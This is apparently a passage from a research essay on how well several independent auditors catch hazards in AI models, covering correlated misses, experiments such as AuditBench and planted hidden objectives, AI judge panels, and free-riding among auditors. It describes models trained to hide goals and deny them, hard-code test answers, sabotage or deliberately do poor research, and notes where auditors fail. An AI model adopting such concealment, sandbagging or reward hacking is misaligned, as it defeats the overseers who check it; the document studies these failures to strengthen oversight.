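| Auditors | Independent misses | Common cause | Unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21.3% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 20.1% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20.0% | 1.4% |

For two auditors, the common cause and unequal difficulty both give a correlation of 0.375. Someone who had tested auditors only in pairs couldn't tell which explanation was right, but would need to know before paying for eight more. More searching will eventually find most of the hazards if they are merely difficult to find, but not if the auditors share a blind spot.

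Taiko Toeda pointed out this limit after replicating Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, and they acknowledge that it applies to their results. A correlation between pairs of auditors shows how high the floor could be, but not whether there is one. It takes at least three auditors to help distinguish the two explanations, and even three may not reveal a small floor.

Even without a floor, assuming independence can lead to large errors. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, bringing the chance of failure below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, but engineers who assumed independence would expect to need only five. A year later, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program, which failed together far more often than independence would predict. However, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton, who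 found that several versions can make a system usefully more reliable even if their failures aren't independent. In the table, three auditors with a common cause miss about half as many hazards as one.

### Auditors with different methods

A hazard that is hard to find with one method may be easy to find with another. Suppose Alpha reads transcripts and Beta analyses the model's internal workings. Alpha misses half of the hazards with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.7, and the reverse is true for Beta. Each misses 40% on average, but the probability that both miss any particular hazard is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. That is less than half of the 16% (0.4 × 0.4) that independence would give.

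In general, the chance of a joint failure is the product of the two methods' average failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulties (Popov and Littlewood, 2004, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*). The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same cases, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. In the example, the covariance is −0.09, so the chance of a joint failure is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

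In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied this reasoning to people who look for faults, as auditors do. They used an experiment in which computer science students examined two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Of the students whose results counted, 27 read the code and 36 tested how the programs behaved. Some faults were much easier to find by one method than by the other. For example, the readers missed one fault 15% of the time, while the testers missed it 94% of the time.

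From these individual results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how pairs would do. Two readers would both miss 24.4% of the faults and two testers 30.6%, but a reader and a tester would both miss 18.9%. If the reader's and tester's misses had been independent, the figure would have been 20.6%. The advantage came mainly from one of the programs. In the other, the two methods had slightly positive covariance, but the mixed pair still missed fewer faults than two readers or two testers.

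They also proved that if the methods are equally effective, spreading the work across them as evenly as possible is best. With five searches and three methods, using two of the methods twice and the third once is better than using one method three times. But if one method is much weaker than another, two searches with the stronger method may find more hazards than one search with each.

### What an "effective number" of auditors measures

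Correlation can also be expressed as the number of independent auditors that a group is worth. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling, in which *n* auditors with correlation *ρ* between each pair count as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

At a correlation of 0.5, three auditors count as 1.5 independent auditors, and adding more never raises that figure above two. By the same formula, a panel of nine AI judges counted as about two independent judges.

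The formula describes the variance of an average. Suppose three auditors each estimate how often a model deceives its users, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of their estimates is as precise as the average of 1.5 independent estimates would be.

But this number can't be used as an exponent to calculate how often all the auditors miss a hazard. In the common-cause example, the correlation is 0.375, so even a very large group counts as no more than 2.67 auditors. Using that as the exponent gives a floor of 0.4^2.67, or about 8.7%, when the true floor is 20%. With unequal difficulty, the correlation is also 0.375, so the same calculation gives a floor of 8.7% when there is no floor. Eckhardt and Lee already doubted that a single correlation could capture how failures coincide, and these examples support that doubt because they have the same correlation but different floors.

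### Dividing the model or searching all of it

In the first comparison of ways to share an audit, dividing the territory and dividing the effort gave the same protection, on the assumption that the auditors' partial searches add up to one full search. They can add up to more if the auditors have different blind spots.

Suppose a model has two equal parts, and two auditors, Alpha and Beta, have two units of effort each. Each auditor has a 20% chance of being blind to a hazard and missing it however much effort they spend. Otherwise, an auditor who spends *x* units on the part with the hazard misses it with probability e^(−*x*), which is 37% for one unit and 14% for two.

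If the auditors split the model, each spends both units on one part. The chance that they miss the hazard is 0.2 + 0.8e^(−2), or 30.8%. If they overlap, each spends one unit on each part. Each then misses the hazard with probability 0.2 + 0.8e^(−1), or 49.4%, but the chance that both miss it is 0.494², or 24.4%. Overlapping therefore makes them less likely to miss the hazard, even though each auditor looks less thorough individually.

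Under both arrangements, the part that contains the hazard gets two units of effort, so overlapping helps only because one auditor may see what the other can't. Under either arrangement, the auditors would miss the hazard 13.5% of the time if they had no blind spots and 30.8% of the time if they had exactly the same ones. If the correlation between their blind spots were 0.5, overlapping auditors would miss it 27.6% of the time, halfway between the two original results.

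When blind spots are independent, the advantage of overlapping is *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − e^(−*x*))², where *b* is the chance that an auditor is blind to the hazard and *x* is the effort each overlapping auditor spends on each part. This can't be negative, so overlapping is never worse on these assumptions. But when auditors have little time, the advantage is tiny. With a fifth of the effort, it falls from 6.4 percentage points to about half a point, because neither auditor searches long enough for its blind spots to matter much.

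Auditors also need time to learn how a training run or monitoring system works before they can search it. Suppose this takes each auditor 0.3 units for every part it examines. An auditor who takes one part then has 1.7 units left to search it, and one who takes both has 0.7 for each. Splitting the parts now misses the hazard 34.6% of the time, slightly less than the 35.7% for overlapping. Overlapping is better if learning takes less than about 0.27 units per part.

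Overlapping becomes the better choice again if the auditors have more time. With four units of time each and the same set-up time of 0.3, they miss a hazard 22.0% of the time if they split the work and 12.0% if they overlap. The two METR staff and their colleague had only six days to investigate the Hugging Face breach, so if they divided the material, they were probably right to do so. Apollo's four months at OpenAI allow more time to check something that another auditor has also examined.

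Apollo's *Theories of Change* recommends that auditing organisations specialise, but also that several of them do each task at once. These aims conflict when the budget is fixed, though auditors can achieve some of both. If set-up takes no time and two auditors each spend a quarter of their time on the other's part, they miss 25.9% of hazards and get about three quarters of the benefit of overlapping completely. If set-up takes a long time, briefly searching the other part may not be worth it, because it takes as much preparation as a full search.

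### What this means for each auditor's duty

A full duty for every auditor protects the public most when the auditors differ from one another. In the common-cause example, Alpha and Beta together miss 25% of hazards. If Gamma does a full search with the same blind spot, the share missed by all three falls to 21.25%. If Gamma does an equally good search whose misses are independent of theirs, that share falls to 10%. Gamma does the same amount of work in both cases, so a duty defined only by hours or care would leave out the more important difference, which is whether Gamma shares the others' blind spot. Auditors should tell one another which tools and evidence they plan to use before they start, so that they can choose different ones.

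The best way to take up slack also depends on what the auditors share. If Gamma doesn't search at all, the chance that everyone misses the hazard rises from 6.4% to 16% when misses are independent, but only from 21.25% to 25% with the common cause. In the second case, Alpha would achieve little by repeating the search Gamma should have done. Singer's principle requires Alpha to prevent harm, not to work a certain number of hours, so Alpha should instead try a method that nobody has used or look for evidence outside the shared logs.

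A fair-share duty is easier to defend when time is short and each part of the model takes a long time to understand. But if the auditors divide the model, no one else will catch a hazard that an auditor misses in their part. For hazards that could kill many people, it would usually be worth paying for a second auditor who uses a different method, even if the auditors divide everything else.

Some common causes are beyond the auditors' control. If the developer gives them all the same incomplete logs, being more diligent won't reduce the risk that they all miss a hazard the logs leave out, and they may not know the logs are incomplete. The developer could reduce this risk by letting at least one auditor collect its own evidence, for example by running the model in an environment where the auditor controls the recording.

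## What experiments with several auditors have measured

To measure how often auditors miss the same hazard, researchers have to know which hazards the model has. They usually plant one, for example by training the model to flatter its users and deny doing so, and then count how often auditors find it. Most of the auditors in these experiments are AI agents, which, unlike people, can repeat a test hundreds of times without remembering the answer.

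### Ten reports on one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model the secret goal of producing whatever answers the scoring system in its training supposedly preferred, such as recipes with chocolate in them. Four teams of people then audited the model. The three teams that could examine the model itself and its training data found the goal, and the team without that access missed it. Four teams and one hazard are too few to calculate a correlation, but a fifth team with the same restricted access might well have missed the goal too, however hard it worked.

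In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same test to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. A single run found the goal 13% of the time, partly because the agent stuck to its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. According to a reading-group handout on the work, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), ten reports were combined.

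If each run succeeds with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or 75%. With four runs, the chance is 43%. Ten combined reports therefore did only about as well as we would expect from four independent auditors.

Correlated misses probably don't explain this. Every run examined the same model for the same goal with the same tools, and the runs differed only by chance, so one run's failure didn't make the next more likely to fail. About three-quarters of the sets of ten reports should have contained the right answer, and the agent that combined the reports seems to have lost it in almost half of those. That isn't surprising, because a set of ten has a 37% chance of containing exactly one right answer and nine wrong ones. The earlier calculations assumed that one auditor's finding is enough to make the developer act, but in this experiment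 one finding apparently often wasn't enough to convince the combining agent.

Anthropic also developed its agent on this same test, which may have inflated the results. It warns that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident.

### Hazards that almost every run finds, and hazards that almost none does

Testing whether auditors tend to miss the same hazards requires many different hazards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, using four training methods for each behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, appear only in certain contexts. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After questioning a model, the agent made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and passed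 if any of them was right. It audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported about 37% in March, but later found an error in some models' training data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments.

Some behaviours were harder to find than others. The agent identified one, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, but identified excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. It reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, and it rarely found a model's habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. If every behaviour were equally hard to find, five runs would find 1 − 0.645⁵, or 89%, of them.

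These figures allow a rough estimate of what five runs would find. If "reliably" means 90% of the time, the agent must find the other nine behaviours about 12% of the time on average to bring the overall average to 35.5%. Five runs would then find far less than 89% of all 14 behaviours: about 64% if the agent finds each of the nine equally often, and only about 42% if it always finds one of the nine and almost never finds the rest.

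The agent also made many wrong guesses along with its successes. If five auditors each submit ten guesses about a model with one planted behaviour, the developer receives 50, most of them wrong.

More runs may not help at all with some behaviours. In another of Anthropic's experiments, according to Boyer, an agent searched for ten planted behaviours, with 50 runs for each. It failed to identify two of them: hard-coding the answers to software tests and deliberately doing poor research. A different agent, which designs tests for a behaviour described to it, also failed on these two.

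AI agents that repair hardware designs show a similar pattern. In *HWRE-Bench* (2026), ten repair runs were imperfect, and each missed one or both of the same two defects and no others. The specification contained the information needed to find both, but random testing rarely reached them.

Software engineers had seen programs written by different people fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, which students at two universities had written from the same specification. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of the million test inputs.

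*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside the 56 main AuditBench models. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an untrained model. If some of the main models also show their behaviour weakly, that may be a simpler explanation for some of the auditors' misses.

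### When a different tool helps more than another run

One AuditBench model was trained to be sceptical of proposed laws on AI. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. At that rate, five runs would find it 28% of the time. The agent did much better with other tools:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 | Chat-only runs needed to do as well |
|---|---|---|
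| None | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features | 8 | 11 |
| Activation oracle, a second model that describes this activity in words | 14 | 32 |
| Text completion with many openings written by another model | 15 | 43 |

The last column is uncertain because it is based on a single success in 16. If the true success rate were 20%, about ten chat-only runs would match one run with the activation oracle. Even then, a developer adding a second auditor should choose one with a better tool over one with the same method.

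Different tools can also be good at finding different behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a set of reports from Petri, an automated auditor that tries out risky scenarios on a model. With the reports, the agent found excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 in chat-only runs, but it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60. Averaged over these two behaviours, two chat-only runs would both miss 27% of the time, and two runs with Petri's reports would both miss 15.4% of the time. One run of each kind would both miss 14.5% of the time, slightly below the 15.6% expected if their misses were independent. The two methods therefore partly cover each other's weaknesses, as reading code and testing it did in the railway signalling experiment. The calculation ignores differences between training methods, and Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these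 two behaviours because the contrast was large.

No tool helped much with the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then penalised in training for confessing it. Nine of the 12 added tools made the agent do worse than with chat alone, and the best tool raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points. A developer who hired auditors with different tools from this list would therefore gain little if its model concealed a hazard this well. Current agents are much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 and would probably find more, but the models they audit are stronger too.

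### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Several auditors might use AI models to read transcripts, as METR's staff did after the Hugging Face breach. They might choose models from different developers to try to avoid a common-cause miss. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. In the main experiment, each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

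The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones by the formula for an effective number. Ghanem and Al-Bander put the correlation at 0.44 because they calculated it from the effective number rounded to two. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

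In an audit, one auditor can stop a release by finding a hazard that the others missed, so how often all nine judges were wrong matters more than how often the majority was. All nine were wrong 51 times in 1,000. A single judge was wrong about 32% of the time, so having nine reduced the failures by more than four fifths. Two or three independent judges would have achieved the same reduction, and nine independent judges would all have been wrong about once in 25,000 cases. Some of the 51 may not be real errors, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences.

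Another weakness of the comparison with audits is that a judge who is right but outvoted can offer only a label, while an auditor who finds a hazard can usually show the others a transcript or a working attack.

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little, because their errors were only slightly less correlated than those of judges from the same company. The pair with the most correlated errors, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By a simplified estimate, ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones, so adding a person may improve a panel more than adding another company's model.

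In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result from a panel with almost the same correlation. They made 21 judges by giving each of seven models three different prompts, and asked them whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the colour is silver". The average correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Yet the majority was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best judge. A developer therefore can't judge from the effective number alone whether a panel is worth having.

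The panel's accuracy may be somewhat inflated. In 89% of cases, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without human review because the panel agreed with it. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found 12 wrong.

Scarinci and colleagues also found a larger benefit from mixing model families than Kohli did. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The benefit was probably larger because Scarinci's same-family judges were one model with different prompts, while Kohli's were different models from one company. For auditors, then, giving the same AI reader new instructions adds less than replacing it with another model.

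In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real audit by asking five AI models to look for mistakes in a set of biology tasks used to test AI agents, such as instructions that contradict the scoring program. Human experts had already found 24 mistakes. The best model found 54.2% of them, and the five together found 20 (83.3%), so all five missed the same four. Five independent auditors as good as the best model would have found 98%, though the fair comparison is somewhat lower because the other four models were weaker.

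The following table compares these results with independence. The AuditBench row is the rough estimate from above, and the others use measured results.

| Experiment | Auditors | One auditor misses | All would miss if independent | All miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 32% | 0.004% | 5.1% |
| Tu and colleagues, benchmark mistakes | 5 | 46% (best model) | 2% | 17% |
| AuditBench, chat only | 5 | 64.5% | 11% | 36–58% |

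In every row, extra auditors catch hazards that one would miss, but the group still misses many more than it would if the auditors' errors were independent. The figures don't show how much of this shortfall comes from shared blind spots and how much from some hazards being harder to find than others. Kohli tried to separate the two by grouping sentences according to how much people disagreed about them. In the main experiment, difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. But a sentence that is easy for people may be hard for AI models, so difficulty could explain more of the shortfall than this measure shows.

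### Auditors who start from another's findings

When the AuditBench agent received Petri's reports, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It still had the same chat tools, but in runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri's reports, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Self-preservation wasn't one of the planted behaviours, and the agent almost never raised it on its own.

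*Audit Without Verification* (2026) measured how a false alarm spreads. An AI auditor reviewed work that had passed through a chain of other AI agents. In 7,996 cases with no defect and no alarm from any agent, the auditor never reported a defect. But when an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent agent in 34% of cases for one type of chain and 63% for another. In the second type of chain, it reported defects more often after a false alarm (75%) than when there was a defect (40%). Treating the auditor's agreement as independent confirmation would therefore often mean counting the earlier agent's mistake twice.

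Reading another auditor's findings doesn't always do harm. In *DeepFact* (2026), AI agents checked factual claims, then each compared its verdicts with another agent's and decided between them. In every pairing, the revised verdicts were more accurate than the reviewed agent's. It made little difference whether the stronger agent reviewed the weaker one or the reverse, because the evidence the two had already collected limited what a review could achieve.

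Timing may explain these results. The agents in *DeepFact* did their own checks before they saw anyone else's, while the AuditBench agent could read Petri's reports before it had formed any ideas. The tasks were too different to confirm this, but auditors would need little extra effort to finish a first search before they exchange findings.

### Separate organisations testing the same model

All of these AI auditors worked for a single research team, which chose their tools and instructions. Organisations such as METR and Apollo have different staff and methods, so their misses may be less correlated, but they often depend on the same developer for access. Measuring the correlation would require several organisations to search the same models for the same hazards and publish what each found and missed.

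In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's leading public models. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results helped it learn about limitations in its own models, so a second tester added something. But the exercise wasn't designed to measure overlap. Each company knew its own models far better than the other's, and neither knew how many hazards there were to find. Their results therefore can't be used to calculate a miss rate, let alone a correlation between the two companies' misses.

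Government institutes have also tested models together, as the American and British ones did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Singapore AISI (2026) describes a more controlled exercise with its South Korean counterpart, on whether AI agents leak data. Both institutes used the same scenarios but built separate systems to run and score them. None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely. A review of the transcripts also found problems with the testing. Some agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, some simulated users switched roles with the agent, and there were gaps in how the automated judges interpreted results.

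Separate systems can expose a mistake in one institute's software, because the two sets of results will differ, but not a hazard that none of the shared scenarios would trigger. If the institutes had also written their own scenarios, they would have covered a wider range of situations but found it harder to explain why their results differed. The most useful result for measuring correlated misses would be a list of the failures each institute's system caught in each scenario.

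The clearest example of a second tester's value is still the attack that CAISI found on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's own testers had presumably missed it, or the company would already have blocked it. But successes like this can't show how often second testers find nothing new, and nobody knows how many hazards both testers missed.

A proper experiment wouldn't have to be very large. In the earlier examples, two auditors both miss the same 16% of hazards if their misses are independent, and the same 25% if their misses have a common cause. Telling these apart with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 145 planted hazards. With three auditors the gap is wider, 6.4% against 21.3%, and about 31 hazards would be enough. Telling a common cause from unequal difficulty with three auditors would take roughly 700 hazards, so that question would need more auditors or a different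 design.

The experiment should include models without a planted hazard, since auditors who always raise an alarm would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic has used such a design on a small scale. It trained three models to sabotage work inside the company, added two harmless ones, and asked a person working with an AI agent to say which were which. If three outside organisations each audited 31 models with planted hazards and ten without, they would do 123 audits in total. That is too many for four-month assessments, but feasible for short tests with AI agents. The organisers would have to plant new hazards, because any auditor could look up the AuditBench behaviours, which are public.

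## How a second auditor changes the effort of the first

The estimates of how often several auditors all miss a hazard assumed that each works as hard alongside the others as it would alone. But an auditor may do less if it expects another to do the laborious part of the search. It may also do more, to avoid being embarrassed if another auditor finds what it missed.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann used a game called the volunteer's dilemma to describe the temptation to do less. Suppose several auditors can each run a deep search that is certain to find a hazard. The search costs an auditor *K*, and if at least one auditor runs it, they all gain *U*, which is more than *K*. They decide at the same time without talking to each other, and each would rather somebody else paid.

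An auditor that searches gets *U* − *K* whatever the others do. An auditor that doesn't search gets *U* if somebody else does and nothing otherwise. If each of *N* auditors skips the search with probability *q*, skipping is worth *U*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)) on average. Auditors will mix the two choices only if both are worth the same, so *q*^(*N* − 1) = *K*/*U*. The chance that nobody searches is therefore

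*q*^*N* = (*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

*Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kwak, Lees and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to model whether people fleeing a building stop to help the injured. If the effort of searching equals a quarter of the search's value to each auditor, the formula gives the following results.

| Auditors | Chance that a given auditor searches | Chance that nobody searches |
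|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 37% | 15.7% |
| 10 | 14% | 21.4% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 25% |

A lone auditor always searches, because nobody else will and the search is worth the effort. Adding auditors makes it more likely that nobody searches.

This result depends on the auditors all behaving alike. The game also has equilibria in which one auditor always searches and the others never do. *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty* (Hillenbrand and Winter, 2017) notes that players who can't communicate will struggle to reach one of these, because nothing identifies who should volunteer. A contract that names one auditor for each question identifies the volunteer, so the dilemma matters most where scopes overlap or are vague.

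People also behave better than the theory predicts. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found in a laboratory test that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected. But groups in which nobody volunteered became rarer as group size increased, whereas the theory predicts the opposite. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025), a field experiment with more than 2,000 online workers, found that team size had no effect on volunteering. Workers tended to volunteer more when they believed their colleagues would, although one volunteer was enough.

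### Choosing how long to search

An auditor usually decides how long to search, not just whether to search. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) models voters who put effort into checking a fact and share it with their contacts if they succeed. Whether more searchers help depends on how the chance of success in the next hour changes as a search goes on.

In the earlier example, auditors who spend *h* hours in total find a hazard with probability 1 − 0.4^(*h*/300). If they haven't found it yet, the next hour is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose each auditor stops when another hour would cost it more than the hour is worth, and all of them value a discovery equally, whoever makes it. The value of another hour then depends only on their combined hours so far. If a lone auditor would do 300 hours, three auditors would do 100 each, so a developer that expected three full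 searches would get the equivalent of one, with the same 0.6 probability of finding the hazard.

Three auditors can even do worse than one. Suppose auditors improve as they learn how the model and its monitoring work, so that an hour of searching is 68% more productive after 300 hours than at the start. A lone auditor might again search for 300 hours and find the hazard with probability 0.6. Under Ginzburg's condition for when each searcher stops, three auditors would each stop after only about 75 hours, too soon to become good at searching, and their joint chance of finding the hazard would fall to 0.42.

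By contrast, adding auditors raises the chance of finding a hazard that an auditor tends to find early or not at all, such as a safeguard that fails against a well-known attack, even though each auditor does less. Ginzburg concludes that better-connected voters learn more about basic facts and less about complicated ones. The hazards that most need several auditors, such as deliberate concealment by a model, are probably more like the complicated facts.

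### Big firms paired with small ones

Sharing the loss from a missed problem can further weaken each auditor's incentive to make an effort. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) models two firms jointly auditing a company's accounts and measures audit quality by the precision of the evidence they gather. In the model, pairing a big firm with a small one can produce less precise evidence than a single auditor would, because the firms free-ride on each other's work.

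A simpler example than their model shows how this can happen. Suppose a lone auditor would bear the whole loss if it missed a hazard, and would therefore search for 300 hours. In a joint audit, a big firm would bear 60% of the loss and a small firm 40%. Each hour is now worth only 60% as much to the big firm, so it stops after about 133 hours. By then, another hour is worth less to the small firm than it costs, so the small firm does nothing. The chance of finding the hazard falls from 60% to 33%. If each firm would instead bear as much loss as the lone auditor, the two together would still search for only 300 hours, the same as the lone auditor.

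*Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013), a research review funded by the Scottish accountants' institute, describes an earlier version of Deng's model. In that version, free-riding was a particular problem when the small firm was less efficient. The company could also shop for a favourable opinion, and competition gave each auditor a reason to please the company.

AI developers choose their auditors too, and the auditors differ greatly in size and access. But Apollo and Transluce will each publish a report under their own name, so neither can use a shared signature to conceal a lack of effort, as the small firm in a joint audit can.

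### When an auditor wants to be the one who finds the hazard

In the volunteer's dilemma, Alpha is happy for Beta to find the hazard. A real auditor in Alpha's position might not be happy if both auditors examined the same training run and only Beta reported the problem.

Suppose finding a hazard is worth *b* to Alpha if nobody else finds it, and *r* if Beta finds it too, because Alpha then avoids looking worse than Beta. If Beta finds the hazard with probability 0.6, finding it is worth 0.4*b* + 0.6*r* to Alpha on average, compared with *b* if Beta were absent. Whatever Beta's chance of success, its presence therefore makes Alpha search harder if *r* is greater than *b*, and less hard if *r* is smaller. An auditor that depends on its reputation may well have a high *r*, but only if outsiders can see which auditor found what. A single joint report, or terms that stop Alpha's and Beta's findings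 from being compared, would remove most of that reputational value.

Some people also like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put participants in groups in which one member had missed out on a $10 bonus. Any other member could give up part of their own bonus to help, and one volunteer was enough. When helping cost $1, 22% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment. That rose to 36% when the experimenters promised to name the person who paid. When helping cost $4, the figures were 15% and 19%, a difference that could easily be chance.

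Credit may therefore do less to encourage a deep search than one that takes little effort. Bergstrom and colleagues think such eager people explain how large projects like Wikipedia survive. Four auditors are a much smaller group. If each independently had a 19% chance of being this eager, there would be a 43% chance that none of them was.

### What two firms add to a company audit

Company audits provide decades of evidence on paired auditors, most of it about cost. IFAC, the international federation of accountancy bodies, compared 110 large French companies that all had joint audits with Britain's FTSE 100 companies, none of which did. In 2017, audits cost 10% to 28% more in France for all but the largest companies. But Ittonen and Peni, whose work Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues review, found lower fees for voluntary joint audits in Denmark, Finland and Sweden.

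Higher fees might pay for more searching or only for more meetings. Denmark stopped requiring joint audits in 2005, which allows a before-and-after comparison. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) covers the country's listed non-financial companies from 2002 to 2010. Joint audits cost more but made no significant difference to abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting adjustments its business doesn't explain. Large abnormal accruals may be a sign of manipulation. Denmark has only about 200 listed companies, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

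The extra cost of a joint audit also shrank over the period. *Leaving a joint audit system* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2014) found that the discounts companies got for switching to one auditor didn't seem to reflect lasting savings.

In some Danish audits, the second firm hardly took part. H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, a French regulator's summary of a study by Jemaa, Jeppesen and Mhirsi, describes "lunch auditors", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. The practice apparently wasn't widespread. When Denmark stopped requiring joint audits, 68% of listed companies chose a single auditor in the first year, and 98% had one by 2019.

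France requires firms that audit jointly to balance their work, but *Joint Audits* (2018) reports that French audits with a more even split had lower quality and higher fees. If free-riding were the main problem, a more even split should have helped. The finding would fit the example above, in which the firms do least when they share the loss equally, because neither has much at stake. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that dividing the work evenly makes it harder to coordinate.

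Other studies are more favourable. Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues (2012), in *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?*, studied listed and private companies in Sweden that chose joint audits. These companies had more cautious accounts, lower abnormal accruals and better credit ratings than others, and they paid substantially higher fees. The result held when the researchers matched them with similar companies that had a single large auditor. But matching can't account for everything that leads a company to hire a second auditor, and careful managers may both want two auditors and keep better accounts.

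In *Mandated joint audits*, Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026) studied a large sample of European companies and found that higher fees in France were associated with lower audit risk, the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. They think the fees paid for extra effort. They reached the same conclusion when they measured audit quality by how readily auditors warned that a company might fail. However, France differs from its neighbours in other ways, including a fixed six-year term for auditors, so the Danish comparison is better evidence about joint audits themselves.

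IFAC concludes that the evidence is unclear, and many of those who disagree have a stake in the answer. Mazars' *The Benefits of Joint Audit* promotes a rule that would bring work to Mazars, an audit firm outside the four largest. Mazars also hosts a study by Marnet, in *Joint Audit & quality*, which argues from psychology that a second firm makes auditors more sceptical. H2A defends a system that it supervises. The four largest firms, which would have to share their clients, emphasise the cost. IFAC represents a profession that includes both sides, and its doubts match the mixed results.

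These studies can't show whether two full searches would find more than a single full search, because joint auditors divide the tests between them. The studies also use fees as a proxy for effort and the accounts as a proxy for quality. Psychologists have measured effort more directly.

### People who check in pairs

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. It is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague is known to be good, and when two people's work is redundant. All three conditions can apply to auditors who examine the same model.

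*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews experiments on people who monitor automated systems together. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, people checked the automation less often when they had a partner. In one such experiment, they checked so much less that two people together did not check a significantly larger share of the automation's decisions than one person alone.

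Cymek then tested people who search one after the other, as two radiologists do when they read the same breast scan. In each of two experiments, participants searched images for rare targets, about 20 of them alone and 40 in pairs. When the second person couldn't see the first person's marks, neither showed signs of loafing. When the second could see them, the second spent significantly less time on each image. The second searchers still found about as many targets as the first and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than individuals did. The AI agent in AuditBench behaved a little like these second searchers, since it questioned a model about a third as often after reading another auditor's reports.

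A colleague's good record can lead an auditor to miss more problems. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds, then missed five of the 24 in the last. Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those who followed the robot found 3.3.

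The robot's partners had therefore become about twice as likely to miss a defect (34% of the time instead of 16%), but they were still worth having. In the last round, the robot correctly marked 19 of the 24 defects and its partners found an average of 3.3 of the other five, for a total of 22.3. A person working alone would find about 20, if the other 19 were as easy to find as those five.

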